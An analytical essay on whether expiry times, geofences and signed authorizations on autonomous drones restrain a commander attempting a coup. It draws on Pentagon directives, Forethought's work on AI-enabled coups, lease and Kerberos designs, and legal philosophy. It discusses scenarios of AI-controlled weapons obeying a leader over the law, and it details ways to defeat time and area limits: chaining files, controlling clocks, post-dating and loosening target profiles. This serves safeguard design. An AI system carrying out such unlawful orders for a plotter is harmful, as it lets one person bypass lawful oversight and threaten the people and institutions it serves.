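# Do expiry times and geofences on autonomous weapons constrain the commander who sets and renews them?

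## Background: permission to fire that ends by itself

An autonomous weapon can, once a person has switched it on, find and attack a target without anyone intervening again. If it may be out of radio contact when it fires, its commander has to give it permission to fire beforehand, and he can attach limits to that permission. An expiry is the time at which the permission lapses without anyone sending a signal. A geofence is a boundary on the map outside which the permission does not apply, and the weapon checks its own position against it. Both limits cap the harm that an outdated order can do, for instance when the front line has moved or a ceasefire has begun. They protect less well against the commander himself if he can also issue a fresh permission, and a commander who means to seize power, or to keep it unlawfully, has a strong reason to issue one.

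### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (Just Security, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). To engage a target is to use force against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes two further classes in the same rules. With a supervised weapon, an operator watches and can halt an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. This class includes many fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves after a person chooses where they should go.

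Such weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar transmitters on its own. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on). Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it reportedly uses AI to choose its targets where radio control is impossible. Some analysts think that Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating fighters in Libya with no data link to an operator, which would make them fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

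Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because somebody chooses to let it act alone. That choice is a grant of engagement authority, meaning permission to select a target and use force against it. The Altius, a drone sold by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with others of its kind, but an operator still makes the final call on every attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If the same drone had engagement authority, it would not have to wait for its operator.

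### Losing contact

A drone can lose its radio link because a hill blocks the signal or an enemy cuts the link. Human Rights Watch (2023) reproduces a Pentagon list of things that may make autonomous weapons fail, including degraded communications, jamming (drowning a signal in noise) and spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals). Sometimes a commander breaks contact on purpose, because a drone that transmits gives away its position.

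Armed forces treat this as a reason to want autonomy. The Congressional Research Service says the expected benefit of these weapons is that they can operate where communications don't work. An article in the defence commentary outlet War on the Rocks describes a US military preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and places human judgment at the moment a person authorizes force, before launch. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were still working out the command's foundations two months later.

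A weapon that has lost its communications link cannot be recalled, so its designers must decide in advance what it does when that happens. They could make it stop attacking at once, but then any enemy with a jammer could disarm it. They could instead let it finish only the attacks an operator had already chosen, which the Department of Defense required of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles in an earlier version of its directive on autonomy. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone strikes on airfields deep inside Russia, came close to this arrangement. Pilots selected the final targets, and the drones could keep correcting their course after losing the signal.

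The remaining option is pre-delegated authority, in which a commander authorizes a system in advance to engage targets without contacting its headquarters. Without a limit, the permission would last until the weapon ran out of fuel or ammunition. An expiry time ends the permission and requires only a clock.

### From the commander's decision to the shot

An authorization is a single grant of authority to engage targets. It has a start time, a duration, an area, and lists of the target types and weapons it covers. Suppose a general is defending a coastal capital, fears a landing and expects the enemy to jam every radio within range. He has forty drones that wait in launch boxes and take off in turn to search for targets. On Monday morning he authorizes them to attack armoured vehicles and landing craft near the city until the end of Thursday, without calling back for approval.

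In simplified terms, the general's staff use mission-planning software to turn his decision into a data file. They draw the boundary on a map, choose target types that the drones' recognition software can tell apart, and enter the times and the serial numbers. The general signs the file electronically. Technicians then load it onto each drone by cable or memory card, or by radio while the link still works.

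| Field | Value in the example | What each drone compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Monday, 06:00 | Its clock |
| Duration | 90 hours, so that expiry falls at midnight at the end of Thursday | Its clock |
| Area | The port, the beaches and the roads into the capital | Its estimate of its own position |
| Target types | Armoured vehicles and landing craft | The output of its recognition software |
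| Weapons covered | Forty drones, by serial number | Its own serial number |

A drone uses a digital signature to distinguish the general's order from a forgery. The signature is a code that a computer calculates from the exact contents of the order and a cryptographic key, a secret number that only the issuer of orders should hold. The drone checks the code using a matching public number that it stores. If the code fits, someone with the key signed this order and nobody has altered it since.

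When a drone's sensors pick up a possible target, its software checks each field of the permission to fire. The signature must be valid, and the drone's serial number must be on the list. Its clock must read between the start and expiry times, the drone must be inside the boundary, and the object must match one of the target types. If any check fails, the drone does not fire. It can run all these checks without a radio link to headquarters. The geofence is easier to defeat than the expiry time, because an enemy who spoofs satellite navigation can make a drone outside the boundary register a position inside it.

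US policy already has requirements close to two of these fields. According to the Congressional Research Service, tests must show that a weapon completes its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and that if it cannot, it breaks off or obtains further input. The check covers times, places and kinds of object, but it cannot establish why the general wants armoured vehicles on those roads destroyed, or whose vehicles they will be.

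### Soldiers who can refuse

That gap matters because a general's own government may have to send armoured vehicles against him. A military coup is an abrupt, illegal seizure of power by members of the armed forces, and it has always needed soldiers who go along with it. Typically a senior officer sends battalions to occupy important buildings, announces over the radio that he is in charge, and waits to see who opposes him.

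Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could change coups, explained why the waiting matters to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he said that hardly anyone in the army wants to shoot fellow soldiers, so each unit tries to end up on the winning side and guesses which side that is from what it expects other units to do. A plotter (a commander or small group trying to use armed systems to take or hold power unlawfully) succeeds by making the outcome look settled. Davidson said that a small force can be enough, such as a loyal tenth of the army if everyone else does nothing.

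The same guessing can also make a plot fail. According to an article from the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation on Jean-Baptiste Gallopin's research, an army's stance during an uprising depends on a few people who act decisively at a moment of general fear, and whose choice can set off a wave of defections or repression. Armies also often refuse without openly defying an order. In Tunisia during the Arab Spring, the army guarded infrastructure but would do little more for the regime, and there seems to have been no express order to fire on the crowds. Refusal is least likely at the top. Research on Middle Eastern militaries from Harvard's Belfer Center found that senior commanders are highly likely to obey when a ruler first tells them to put down a revolt, so much then depends on the ranks below them.

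Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works, begins with every ruler's dependence on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems that obey one person replace them, that person no longer has to win anyone over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about systems with hidden loyalties, and about a few insiders keeping the strongest AI to themselves, but only the argument about open obedience to a leader bears on authorizations.

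Their military scenario begins without a conspiracy. As tension with a rival state rises, officials hurriedly buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody makes clear which should prevail when the two conflict, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. Davidson went further in the interview with Filan, saying that it might be entirely legal under current US law to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. A plotter also would not need to automate the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

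The argument rests on strong, openly stated assumptions about capability. Its authors have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. They wrote in 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more advanced than any then available and, for systems loyal to a leader, on its deployment inside armies and governments. They thought such AI plausible within five or ten years, citing many researchers and industry leaders, but acknowledged wide disagreement. They do not assume that a single company leads the field, that the state is an autocracy, or that anyone has solved the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They expect militaries to be cautious and to scrutinise what they buy, but fear that competition or a crisis will wear down that caution.

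A drone with an authorization on board can do less than a robot soldier, since it cannot occupy a ministry or arrest anybody. People still have to charge it, arm it and load its file, and each of them can refuse. Pre-delegated authority removes every chance to refuse after that point. A gunner can change his mind when he sees that the tanks on the road are his own army's. Once the technicians have loaded the forty drones, no gunner can stop the attack, and at the time of loading the order looked like ordinary coastal defence. This narrower danger requires only recognition software good enough to find a vehicle, not superhuman AI, so it could arise well before the robot armies that Forethought describes. It is also smaller, because although drones that threaten the roads into a capital can make other units hesitate while the army decides whom to follow, this helps a plotter only if he already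 has people to occupy the buildings.

### Lock-in

Such a threat helps the plotter for as long as his drones are permitted to fire. Lock-in is a plotter's continued control of armed systems after those entitled to remove him have withdrawn their consent. The lock-in time is the longest the systems can keep engaging targets for him after that withdrawal. In writing about AI, the word can refer to much longer control, as when Filan asks whether a small group could "lock in their power permanently", but the lock-in of a drone force may last only days.

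Suppose the government lawfully dismisses the general at noon on Monday. His drones have permission to fire until midnight at the end of Thursday, so the lock-in time is 84 hours. Jamming has cut them off, so no message about the dismissal can reach them. The remote off-switch that Forethought lists among its safeguards would not help, because it also needs a link. The general's signature still passes the check, because a signature ties an order to a key and does not show whether the key's holder is still in command. If the government sends an armoured column along the coast road to enforce the dismissal, the column matches every field of the authorization.

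In general, if those entitled to remove a plotter withdraw their consent at time W, and his last valid authorization expires at time E, the lock-in time is at most E − W. It may be shorter if the weapons run out of power first. A small quadcopter in the air drains its battery in well under an hour, so the full 84 hours is a danger only with weapons that can wait, as the general's do in their boxes.

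The figure also holds only if no new authorization reaches the drones after noon on Monday. If the general still has his key and one technician with a cable is still willing to work for him, he can change E by loading another file on Thursday evening.

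## Whether a limit binds a person who can lift it

An expiry time can cap the harm of an outdated order, and it might also restrain the general who gave the order. To cap the harm, the limit only has to take effect when nobody does anything. To restrain the general, it has to hold while he works against it, even though he set it and can sign an extension. A limit that works well against outdated orders therefore does not necessarily stop a general who is plotting, though this is easy to miss because the same clock serves both purposes.

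### Expiry among honest machines

Computing offers a clear example of using expiry to guard against outdated orders. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addresses a problem with shared files. A central server held the files, and each workstation kept copies of those it used so that it did not have to fetch them every time. These copies became outdated when somebody changed the original. If the server had to wait for approval from every workstation with a copy before making a change, one crashed machine could block the change indefinitely. If it went ahead without approval, a workstation that had lost its connection would keep using the old version.

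A lease gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". When a workstation fetches a file, the server guarantees that nobody will change it for, say, ten seconds without that workstation's approval. The workstation can use its copy without asking the server during that time, but has to ask again afterwards. Anyone who wants to install a new version waits until each holder has agreed or its lease has run out, so a machine that has crashed or dropped off the network delays the change by a few seconds at most, even if no message reaches it.

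A drone carrying an authorization is like the workstation, its commander is like the server, and a ceasefire or a dismissal is like the change waiting to take effect. Gray and Cheriton also describe the Andrew file system, whose leases in effect never expired. It relied on the server to notify workstations of changes, and a workstation that missed a notice could go on using old data until it next contacted the server. The system's designers limited this error by making workstations check in every ten minutes. A drone that keeps its permission until somebody recalls it has the same weakness, and it cannot check in at all while its communications are jammed.

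Using a record of one workstation's file traffic, Gray and Cheriton estimated that a ten-second lease cut the messages needed to keep copies current to a tenth of what constant checking required. They estimated that the server's total traffic would be only 4.5 per cent higher than with a lease that never ended. This result does not carry over to weapons, because a workstation can renew its lease after ten seconds and a jammed drone cannot. The drone's permission has to last as long as its commander expects the jamming to last. A general may therefore have a good reason to want ninety hours, but a dishonest general can give the same reason.

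Leases also need a margin for clocks that disagree. If the server grants a term t, the grant takes time d to arrive, and the two clocks may differ by up to ε, the holder can rely on the lease only for t − d − ε. Subtracting ε makes the holder stop early rather than late if the clocks disagree. A drone built this way, with permission to attack until midnight and a clock that might run five minutes slow, would stop attacking when its clock read 23:55.

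All this assumes that the holder stops when its time is up. Gray and Cheriton's scheme tolerates crashes and lost messages, but not certain "Byzantine" failures, in which a part behaves arbitrarily instead of stopping. They give a slow clock as one example, since the holder may go on using a lease that has expired on the server.

In Gray and Cheriton's scheme, the server sets the length of each lease and can usually renew it without limit. For standard files that many people read and few change, they suggest that the server broadcast renewals at regular intervals, so that the leases lapse only when somebody wants to make a change. While a change is waiting, however, the server grants no new leases on that file, because a stream of them could delay the change forever. Applied to the drones, this rule would stop all renewals once the general's dismissal was waiting to take effect. The rule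 works in a file system because the server gains nothing by keeping the old version. The general, who does the server's job for the drones, would have a reason to break the rule, because the waiting change is his own removal.

### The commander's intention as the yardstick

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09. It requires the time and area of an attack to be "consistent with commander and operator intentions", but sets no number of hours or kilometres and leaves the people using the weapon to decide both.

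Suppose the general's drones fell under this directive, and on Wednesday they destroyed three government armoured vehicles on the coast road. They would have complied with every field of the authorization and done exactly what he intended. The attack would also not count as an unintended engagement, which the glossary defines as force against people or objects "that commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US military operations. A lawyer could argue that a mutinous general's attack is not a US military operation, so his intention should not count, and that may well persuade a court. But a test engineer still has to compare the weapon's behaviour with somebody's stated intention, and gets that statement from the commander.

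The department requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the damage "unauthorized parties" could do, and it makes several officials responsible for watching for interference, both in testing and after a weapon enters service. The general is an authorized party on Monday morning. When the government dismisses him at noon, he arguably becomes an unauthorized one, so on a generous reading designers ought to plan for him too. Their protections would still not stop him, because he doesn't tamper with the weapons or forge a signature. He lets a valid order run, and on Thursday he signs another with a key that the drones still accept.

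The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), used the same yardstick for time and had no rule about area.

| Point | Department of Defense, 2012 | Department of Defense, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Attacks finish in a timeframe that fits commander and operator intentions | The same |
| Area | No rule | Attacks stay in an area that fits the same intentions |
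| Outsiders | Guard against losing control of the weapon to unauthorized parties | Guard against unauthorized parties interfering with its operation |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles may not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver of senior review in urgent need | Possible, but never for the legal review | Possible, with no such exception in the waiver clause |

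The new rule on area makes the directive better at preventing weapons from acting on outdated orders, since a drone that chases a truck across a border can be within its time limit but outside its intended area. The directive still judges both limits by what commanders and operators intend. The 2012 wording on outsiders comes closer to addressing a plotter, because "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" fairly describes a dismissed general keeping his drones.

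The directive does put some limits on commanders from above. Anyone who authorizes these weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, the instructions on when troops may use force. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar panel must approve them again before they enter service. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments or target sets later change substantially. A US commander could not lawfully turn an approved anti-landing drone into one that hunts cars in a city without returning to that panel for approval.

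The directive's list of changes that trigger a review does not include duration. The officials approve a type of weapon, and nothing in the directive requires them to see the individual authorizations that a commander later issues for it, whether those last ninety hours or ninety days. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent military need, and a commander who expects an invasion is likely to claim such a need. Even then, a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct a legal review, but that review covers buying or modifying the weapon, not a commander's orders to use it.

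### The update that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the defence secretary to issue a new version of the directive within ninety days and review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published its analysis of the Pentagon's definitions. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

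The memorandum sets no limit on duration or area and does not instruct anyone to set one. Its stated purpose for the update is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The definition of the chain of command could help constrain a commander, even though respecting that chain seems at first only to strengthen his position. It means a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A dismissed general no longer has a place in that succession, and a coup is not a lawful objective. If the department wrote this definition into the test for time and area, a weapon would have to match the intentions of a lawful chain of command instead of those of whoever holds the key. This would change the standard, but a drone could not apply it unaided, because no field in an authorization records whether the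 signatory still holds the post.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI within the military chain of command rather than with an external regulator. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable a system the armed forces depend on.

The president did limit officials who can grant exceptions to a different rule, which requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly breach the new AI policy. An agency head may grant an exception for no more than a year and must report it in writing to two White House advisers within thirty days. The memorandum has no rule on whether the agency head may grant another exception when the first runs out. The 2023 directive places no such time limit or reporting requirement on a commander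 who authorizes armed drones.

The Pentagon's public assurances also rest on the commander. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text envisions systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, and allows that future wars may require completely autonomous ones. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said the department's technology "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". That addresses the fear that a machine will choose its own targets, but not fears about what the commander will decide.

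### The Red Cross and the United Nations

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, recommended in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons that states restrict how long such weapons operate, over what area and on what scale, so that a person can exercise judgment about each specific attack. In a UN expert group's 2023 report, states agreed that they should, when necessary, limit the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation and the types of target it can attack. Neither text gives a figure or specifies who within a state should choose it, so a state that let its general set his own limit of ninety hours could claim to follow both.

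The expert group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the treaty's members, at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, gave the group two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding text at once, as 163 of them had urged in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. The ICRC still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. The general's drones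 attack vehicles, so the ban on targeting people would not cover them, even though the vehicles have crews.

Even a strong treaty might not apply to a coup. Since states amended it in 2001, the convention has covered civil wars but not riots or isolated acts of violence, and a coup that ends within three days could count as isolated violence unless the drafters give the new treaty a wider scope. A treaty also works by obliging a state to control its officers, so it is weakest when those officers are taking over the state.

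### The argument from release

The doubt about all these limits can be set out as an argument.

1. A limit does not bind someone who can release himself from it whenever he likes.
2. A commander who issues authorizations can release himself from an expiry time or a geofence whenever he likes, by issuing another authorization.
3. Therefore expiry times and geofences do not bind the commander who issues them.

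Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for the premise about release in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he argued that the laws of a state do not bind the sovereign who makes them. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and Hobbes reasoned that someone who can be free when he wishes is already free. He held more generally that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", because such a person can always release himself.

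Unlike a sovereign, the general has a government above him, and after noon on Monday he has no right to sign anything. But until someone changes the key the drones accept, he can still use his own to lift their limits, just as Hobbes's sovereign can repeal the laws he made.

The conclusion is only about whether a limit restrains the commander. If the general dies on Monday afternoon, his drones will stop at midnight on Thursday anyway, so they will not break a ceasefire that begins on Friday. Someone who accepts the argument can still think that expiry times are among the most useful safeguards an autonomous weapon has.

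### Ropes, letters and referendums

People can bind themselves, and the economist Thomas Schelling studied how. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he argued that a party to a conflict can gain by making its own retreat impossible, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Later, in his work on self-command, he described a clinic in Denver that treated people addicted to cocaine. A patient could write a letter confessing to his addiction and leave it with the clinic, which would mail it if a random test found the drug. Schelling's example was a doctor who addressed his letter to the state board that licensed him. The doctor could still take cocaine, but he could not get the letter back.

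*Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the social theorist Jon Elster, takes its title from the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. Ulysses had stopped the sailors' ears with wax and ordered them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Elster held that a private resolution does not bind the person who makes it. People bind themselves only by setting up something in the outside world that makes them less likely to choose otherwise later. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he listed removing the option, delaying it and adding costs to it among the ways to do this.

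These cases partly support Hobbes. The ropes hold because the sailors control them, and the letter works because the clinic keeps it. A man who ties himself to the mast with a slipknot he can reach is no more bound than the general with his key. But Schelling and Elster show that a limit can work even when release is possible. The doctor can still break his rule, and the consequences may be enough to stop him.

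Ulysses wanted to be bound, but a general already planning a coup will set himself loose limits. Self-binding can help only if he sets the limits while he is still loyal, or if the army sets them for all its generals before any of them has a reason to object. Elster came to doubt that constitutions resemble Ulysses at the mast, because the people who write them are usually trying to bind others. That difference isn't a problem for a government worried about its generals, since it wants to bind others too.

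The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied that logic prevents a lawmaker from binding itself. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he compared passing a statute with making a promise. Someone who promises uses a power that existing rules give him to place himself under an obligation, and only the person he promised can release him. A legislature, too, has its power only through rules about who may pass laws and how, and those rules can limit what it is able to enact. Hart thought the accepted rule in Britain was that no Parliament could bind later ones, so each new Parliament starts with full power. He treated this as a fact about what British courts and officials accept. They could instead have accepted a Parliament able to limit itself permanently.

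Australian judges enforced a limit of roughly this kind. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish its upper house or to repeal the law itself. After a new government was elected, both houses passed bills to repeal the law and abolish the upper house without a referendum. The courts stopped the bills, and in 1932 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal, confirmed the ruling. The limit held because an older British statute required colonial legislatures to follow the procedure set by the law in force, and because the judges did not answer to the new government.

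Software on a drone can crudely do the judges' job. If it accepts every file that carries the general's signature, he starts each day with full power, like the British Parliament in Hart's account. If it rejects any authorization that lasts longer than a maximum he cannot change, a longer order is void even with his signature. Engineers choose between these designs, so whether a commander can reissue at will depends on the particular system, which someone can alter.

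This shows the weak point in the argument from release, which is that "whenever he likes" has two meanings. If it means that the general can free himself at once, alone and without effort or penalty, Hobbes's premise is hard to deny. But the premise about commanders is then false of many systems, including the general's, since he needs a technician with a cable. If the phrase means only that he can free himself eventually if he tries, the premise about commanders is usually true, but Hobbes's premise is false, because the doctor in Denver could also free himself eventually. Both premises are true only where a commander can renew at once, alone and without effort or penalty.

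It makes more sense to treat constraint as a matter of degree. A limit constrains the commander who set it to the extent that exceeding it takes time, requires help from people who might refuse, or gives others a better chance of stopping him than they would have without the limit. An expiry time that he can renew from his desk with one click does none of this.

### What a renewal costs the general

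On Thursday the general must renew his drones' expiry time or lose them at midnight. Because of jamming, he can't do this by radio and has to send people to the launch boxes. If each drone takes ten minutes, one technician needs six hours and forty minutes for all forty and has to start by 17:20. Four technicians would finish in under two hours. That delay is minor compared with the 84 hours he has already had, unless government troops are close.

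The technicians matter more, because by Thursday evening they have had three days to learn that the government has dismissed the man who signed the new file. If Monday's file had no expiry, a technician who wanted to stop the general would have to go out and disarm the weapons, perhaps in front of officers loyal to the general. With an expiry, he can stay away and let the permission lapse. Tunisia's army also refused by not acting, but its soldiers might have had to fire on crowds. A technician plugging a cable into a box never sees the target, so fewer technicians may refuse.

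The general needs only one technician who is willing to load the renewal file. Suppose there are ten, and each refuses with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so he gets his renewal almost nine times in ten even though most of his staff oppose him. The independence assumption is doubtful, because technicians may follow colleagues who have already refused or complied. If the renewal instead needed the consent of one particular person, that person's refusal would be enough to stop it.

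A renewal also leaves a signed file. Thursday's order is evidence that the general kept armed drones in operation after his government had removed him, whereas he was entitled to give Monday's. An officer who thinks the coup may fail will hesitate to sign such an order. One who is sure of winning expects to control the courts, and if the only copy is on his own staff's computers, he can have it deleted.

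All these difficulties depend on how the files reach the drones. The jamming that blocks the government's message also stops the general from renewing by radio, so he has to rely on people. In a quiet capital with good communications, he could renew all forty from his office. The government's message could then get through too, but the drones would act on it only if they accepted the government's key. If his software sent out renewals automatically, as Gray and Cheriton's server does for standard files, nobody would have a chance to refuse.

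The general also decides when he will next need his technicians to renew the file. A ninety-hour expiry constrains a general who had no plot on Monday morning and turned to one after his dismissal, because he set the expiry honestly and now has to ask his technicians again. A general who was already plotting on Monday would have set it to thirty days and given the jamming as his reason. The other units would have decided whom to follow long before his drones needed a new file.

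## Extending, chaining and widening an authorization

An army could cap every authorization at 72 hours to stop the general from giving himself thirty days. He would still want armed drones on the thirtieth day, and to get them he could rewrite the current authorization, sign more authorizations, or influence what the drones check them against.

| Route | What the commander does | Field that changes |
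|---|---|---|
| Extending | Lengthens an authorization that is already running | Duration |
| Chaining | Issues authorizations one after another, so that each begins when the last one ends | None in the running file, but each new file has a later start |
| Widening | Enlarges what an authorization covers | Area, target types or weapons covered |
| Control of the clock or position | Influences the reading that a drone compares with its limits | None |
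| Loose reading | Counts more objects as a permitted target type | None |

The ICRC (2026) wants states to limit much the same fields as those in the table. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into machines, would fix a mission's area, period and target classes in advance if the weapon may lose contact. The weapon's authority "ends at the limits the commander set", even when headquarters cannot reach it. These limits restrain the weapon, but the commander is still free to set new ones.

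### Renewals and new grants

Extending an authorization is the easiest route to close. If the general edits Monday's file on Wednesday to add three days, a drone can refuse any end time more than 72 hours after the original start. Kerberos, a system that lets people prove who they are to computers on a network, has a similar limit. Its central server issues tickets that expire at a set time. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005) describes renewable tickets with two expiry times, one for the current copy and a later one after which the server will not renew the ticket. Microsoft describes the later time as a limit on the cumulative lifetime of all the copies.

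This arrangement protects against a thief who has stolen a ticket. Neuman's reason for it is that fetching a new short-lived ticket each time would require long-term access to the user's secret key. The general has his secret key, so when the cumulative limit stops him from extending Monday's file, he can sign a new file with a new limit, which is chaining.

An army that forbids extending or chaining authorizations has to recognise when someone does it, and some cases are hard to classify. Suppose that on Monday the general signs a second file, which starts the following Monday. He has not extended the running file, which is unchanged, and the two files do not quite form a chain, because the drones have no permission between Thursday morning and the following Monday. The second file is a new grant with a later start date, like a post-dated ticket in Kerberos. The Kerberos server issues such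 a ticket in an invalid state, and the user must return it for validation after the start time, which the server refuses if the ticket has been reported stolen. A jammed drone cannot contact a server, so the general's second file takes effect even if the government dismissed him a week earlier. The gap does little to help the government, because his last valid authorization now expires on the second Thursday and an armoured column that uses the gap has to be off the road by Monday.

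A second drone with the same orders is harder to classify. If the general adds its serial number to the existing file, he widens the weapons field and no time limit changes. Giving the drone its own file for the same 72 hours has the same effect, so the army should count that as widening too. But if the second drone's permission starts when the first drone's ends, he has chained across weapons. The coast road is then under threat for 144 hours, even though neither drone has more than 72 hours and the general renews nothing. With forty drones used in turn, he could cover the road for 120 days. A rule could catch this by counting hours of permission over a place instead of renewals per weapon.

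### Changing what the limits mean

Whoever controls a drone's clock controls when its authorization expires. If the clock runs at half speed, a 72-hour authorization lasts 144 hours, and if the clock is stopped, the authorization never expires. The commander would not have to sign anything, and an inspector would find a lawful 72-hour authorization in the file. Neuman requires that if machines set their clocks over a network, the method must be secure against network attackers. Such a rule does not restrain a commander whose own subordinates maintain the clocks unless the drones can also check the time against a source he does not run.

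A constant error in a drone's estimate of its own position moves its geofence without enlarging it. If the estimate is always 30 km too far east, the drone will attack in an area of the same size and shape 30 km west of the one on the map, and will no longer attack in any part of the original area that lies outside the new one. But if the general can vary the error at will, the fence doesn't constrain him, because he can make any place register as inside.

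Legal time limits have the same weakness when the people they bind also decide how the time is counted. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 US law, requires a president who starts hostilities without approval from Congress to end them within 60 days unless lawmakers agree to more. As that deadline arrived in the 2026 war with Iran, Pete Hegseth told senators that "the 60-day clock pauses or stops in a ceasefire". President Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had terminated, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026), although a US naval blockade of Iranian ports continued. Katherine Yon Ebright, a war powers specialist at the Brennan Center, objected that nothing in the law suggests the clock can pause, according to Weber's *White House claims Iran war ‘terminated’*.

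Presidents have also stretched the law without amending it, by interpreting its wording narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air strikes on Libya past the sixtieth day, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". The Clinton administration argued in 1993 that it needed no approval for strikes in Somalia because the hostilities were not "sustained".

The general can widen the term "armoured vehicles" without editing the file. An autonomous weapon attacks what its sensors match to a generalized "target profile", according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*. The file names only a type of target, and the profile in the recognition software determines which vehicles match it. If the general's staff install a looser profile that also matches police trucks and bank vans, the field still reads "armoured vehicles" and the signature still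 passes. An officer who compares Monday's file with Thursday's will find no sign of the widening. The general doesn't need a looser profile to attack the government's tanks, which are armoured vehicles on any reading.

*Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, recommends banning systems that could change the conditions under which they will apply force. The ban would cover a drone that rewrites its own target profile, but it is less clear whether it would cover one whose profile the commander's staff rewrite.

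### Thirty files of 72 hours

Even if the clocks are accurate, the profile is narrow and the 72-hour maximum holds, the general can sign as many files as he likes. If he signs thirty on Monday morning, each starting when the one before it ends, every file is within the maximum, but together they run for 30 × 72 = 2,160 hours, or 90 days.

The army could respond by limiting how far ahead an authorization may start, as Neuman allows a Kerberos server to do with post-dated tickets. If the general loses the power to sign at time L, and no authorization may start more than P after signing or last longer than T, then his last authorization ends by L + P + T. If T is 72 hours and P is 24, his drones lose their permission at most 96 hours after L. If every authorization must start when he signs it, P is zero and the limit is 72 hours.

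| Rule on start dates | End of the last authorization, counted from the moment he loses the power to sign | If he keeps the power to sign |
|---|---|---|
| None, and he has just signed thirty in a row | 90 days | No limit |
| Start within 24 hours of signing | At most 96 hours | No limit |
| No post-dating, and one live authorization per weapon | At most 72 hours | No limit |

The 90 days are only an example, because a general who signed a hundred files would have 300 days. The 72 hours are a maximum, and the ban on post-dating is enough to set it. Allowing each weapon only one live authorization does not shorten that maximum, though it does affect the area he can threaten.

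These figures run from the loss of signing power, which may come well after the dismissal. Jammed drones cannot receive notice that the government has cancelled the general's key, so he keeps signing power until somebody takes his signing device, and L never arrives if nobody does. If the government dismisses him at noon on Monday and seizes the device at noon on Wednesday, the 48-hour delay raises the lock-in time to as much as 120 hours without post-dating and 144 with the 24-hour rule.

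A rule on start dates also needs someone other than the general to certify that the date is genuine. If a drone starts counting when a technician loads the file, an undated file can be stored for months and still give 72 hours. If the general writes the signing date himself, he can prepare a stack of files on Monday with dates spread over the coming weeks, and a drone cannot distinguish them from files signed on those dates.

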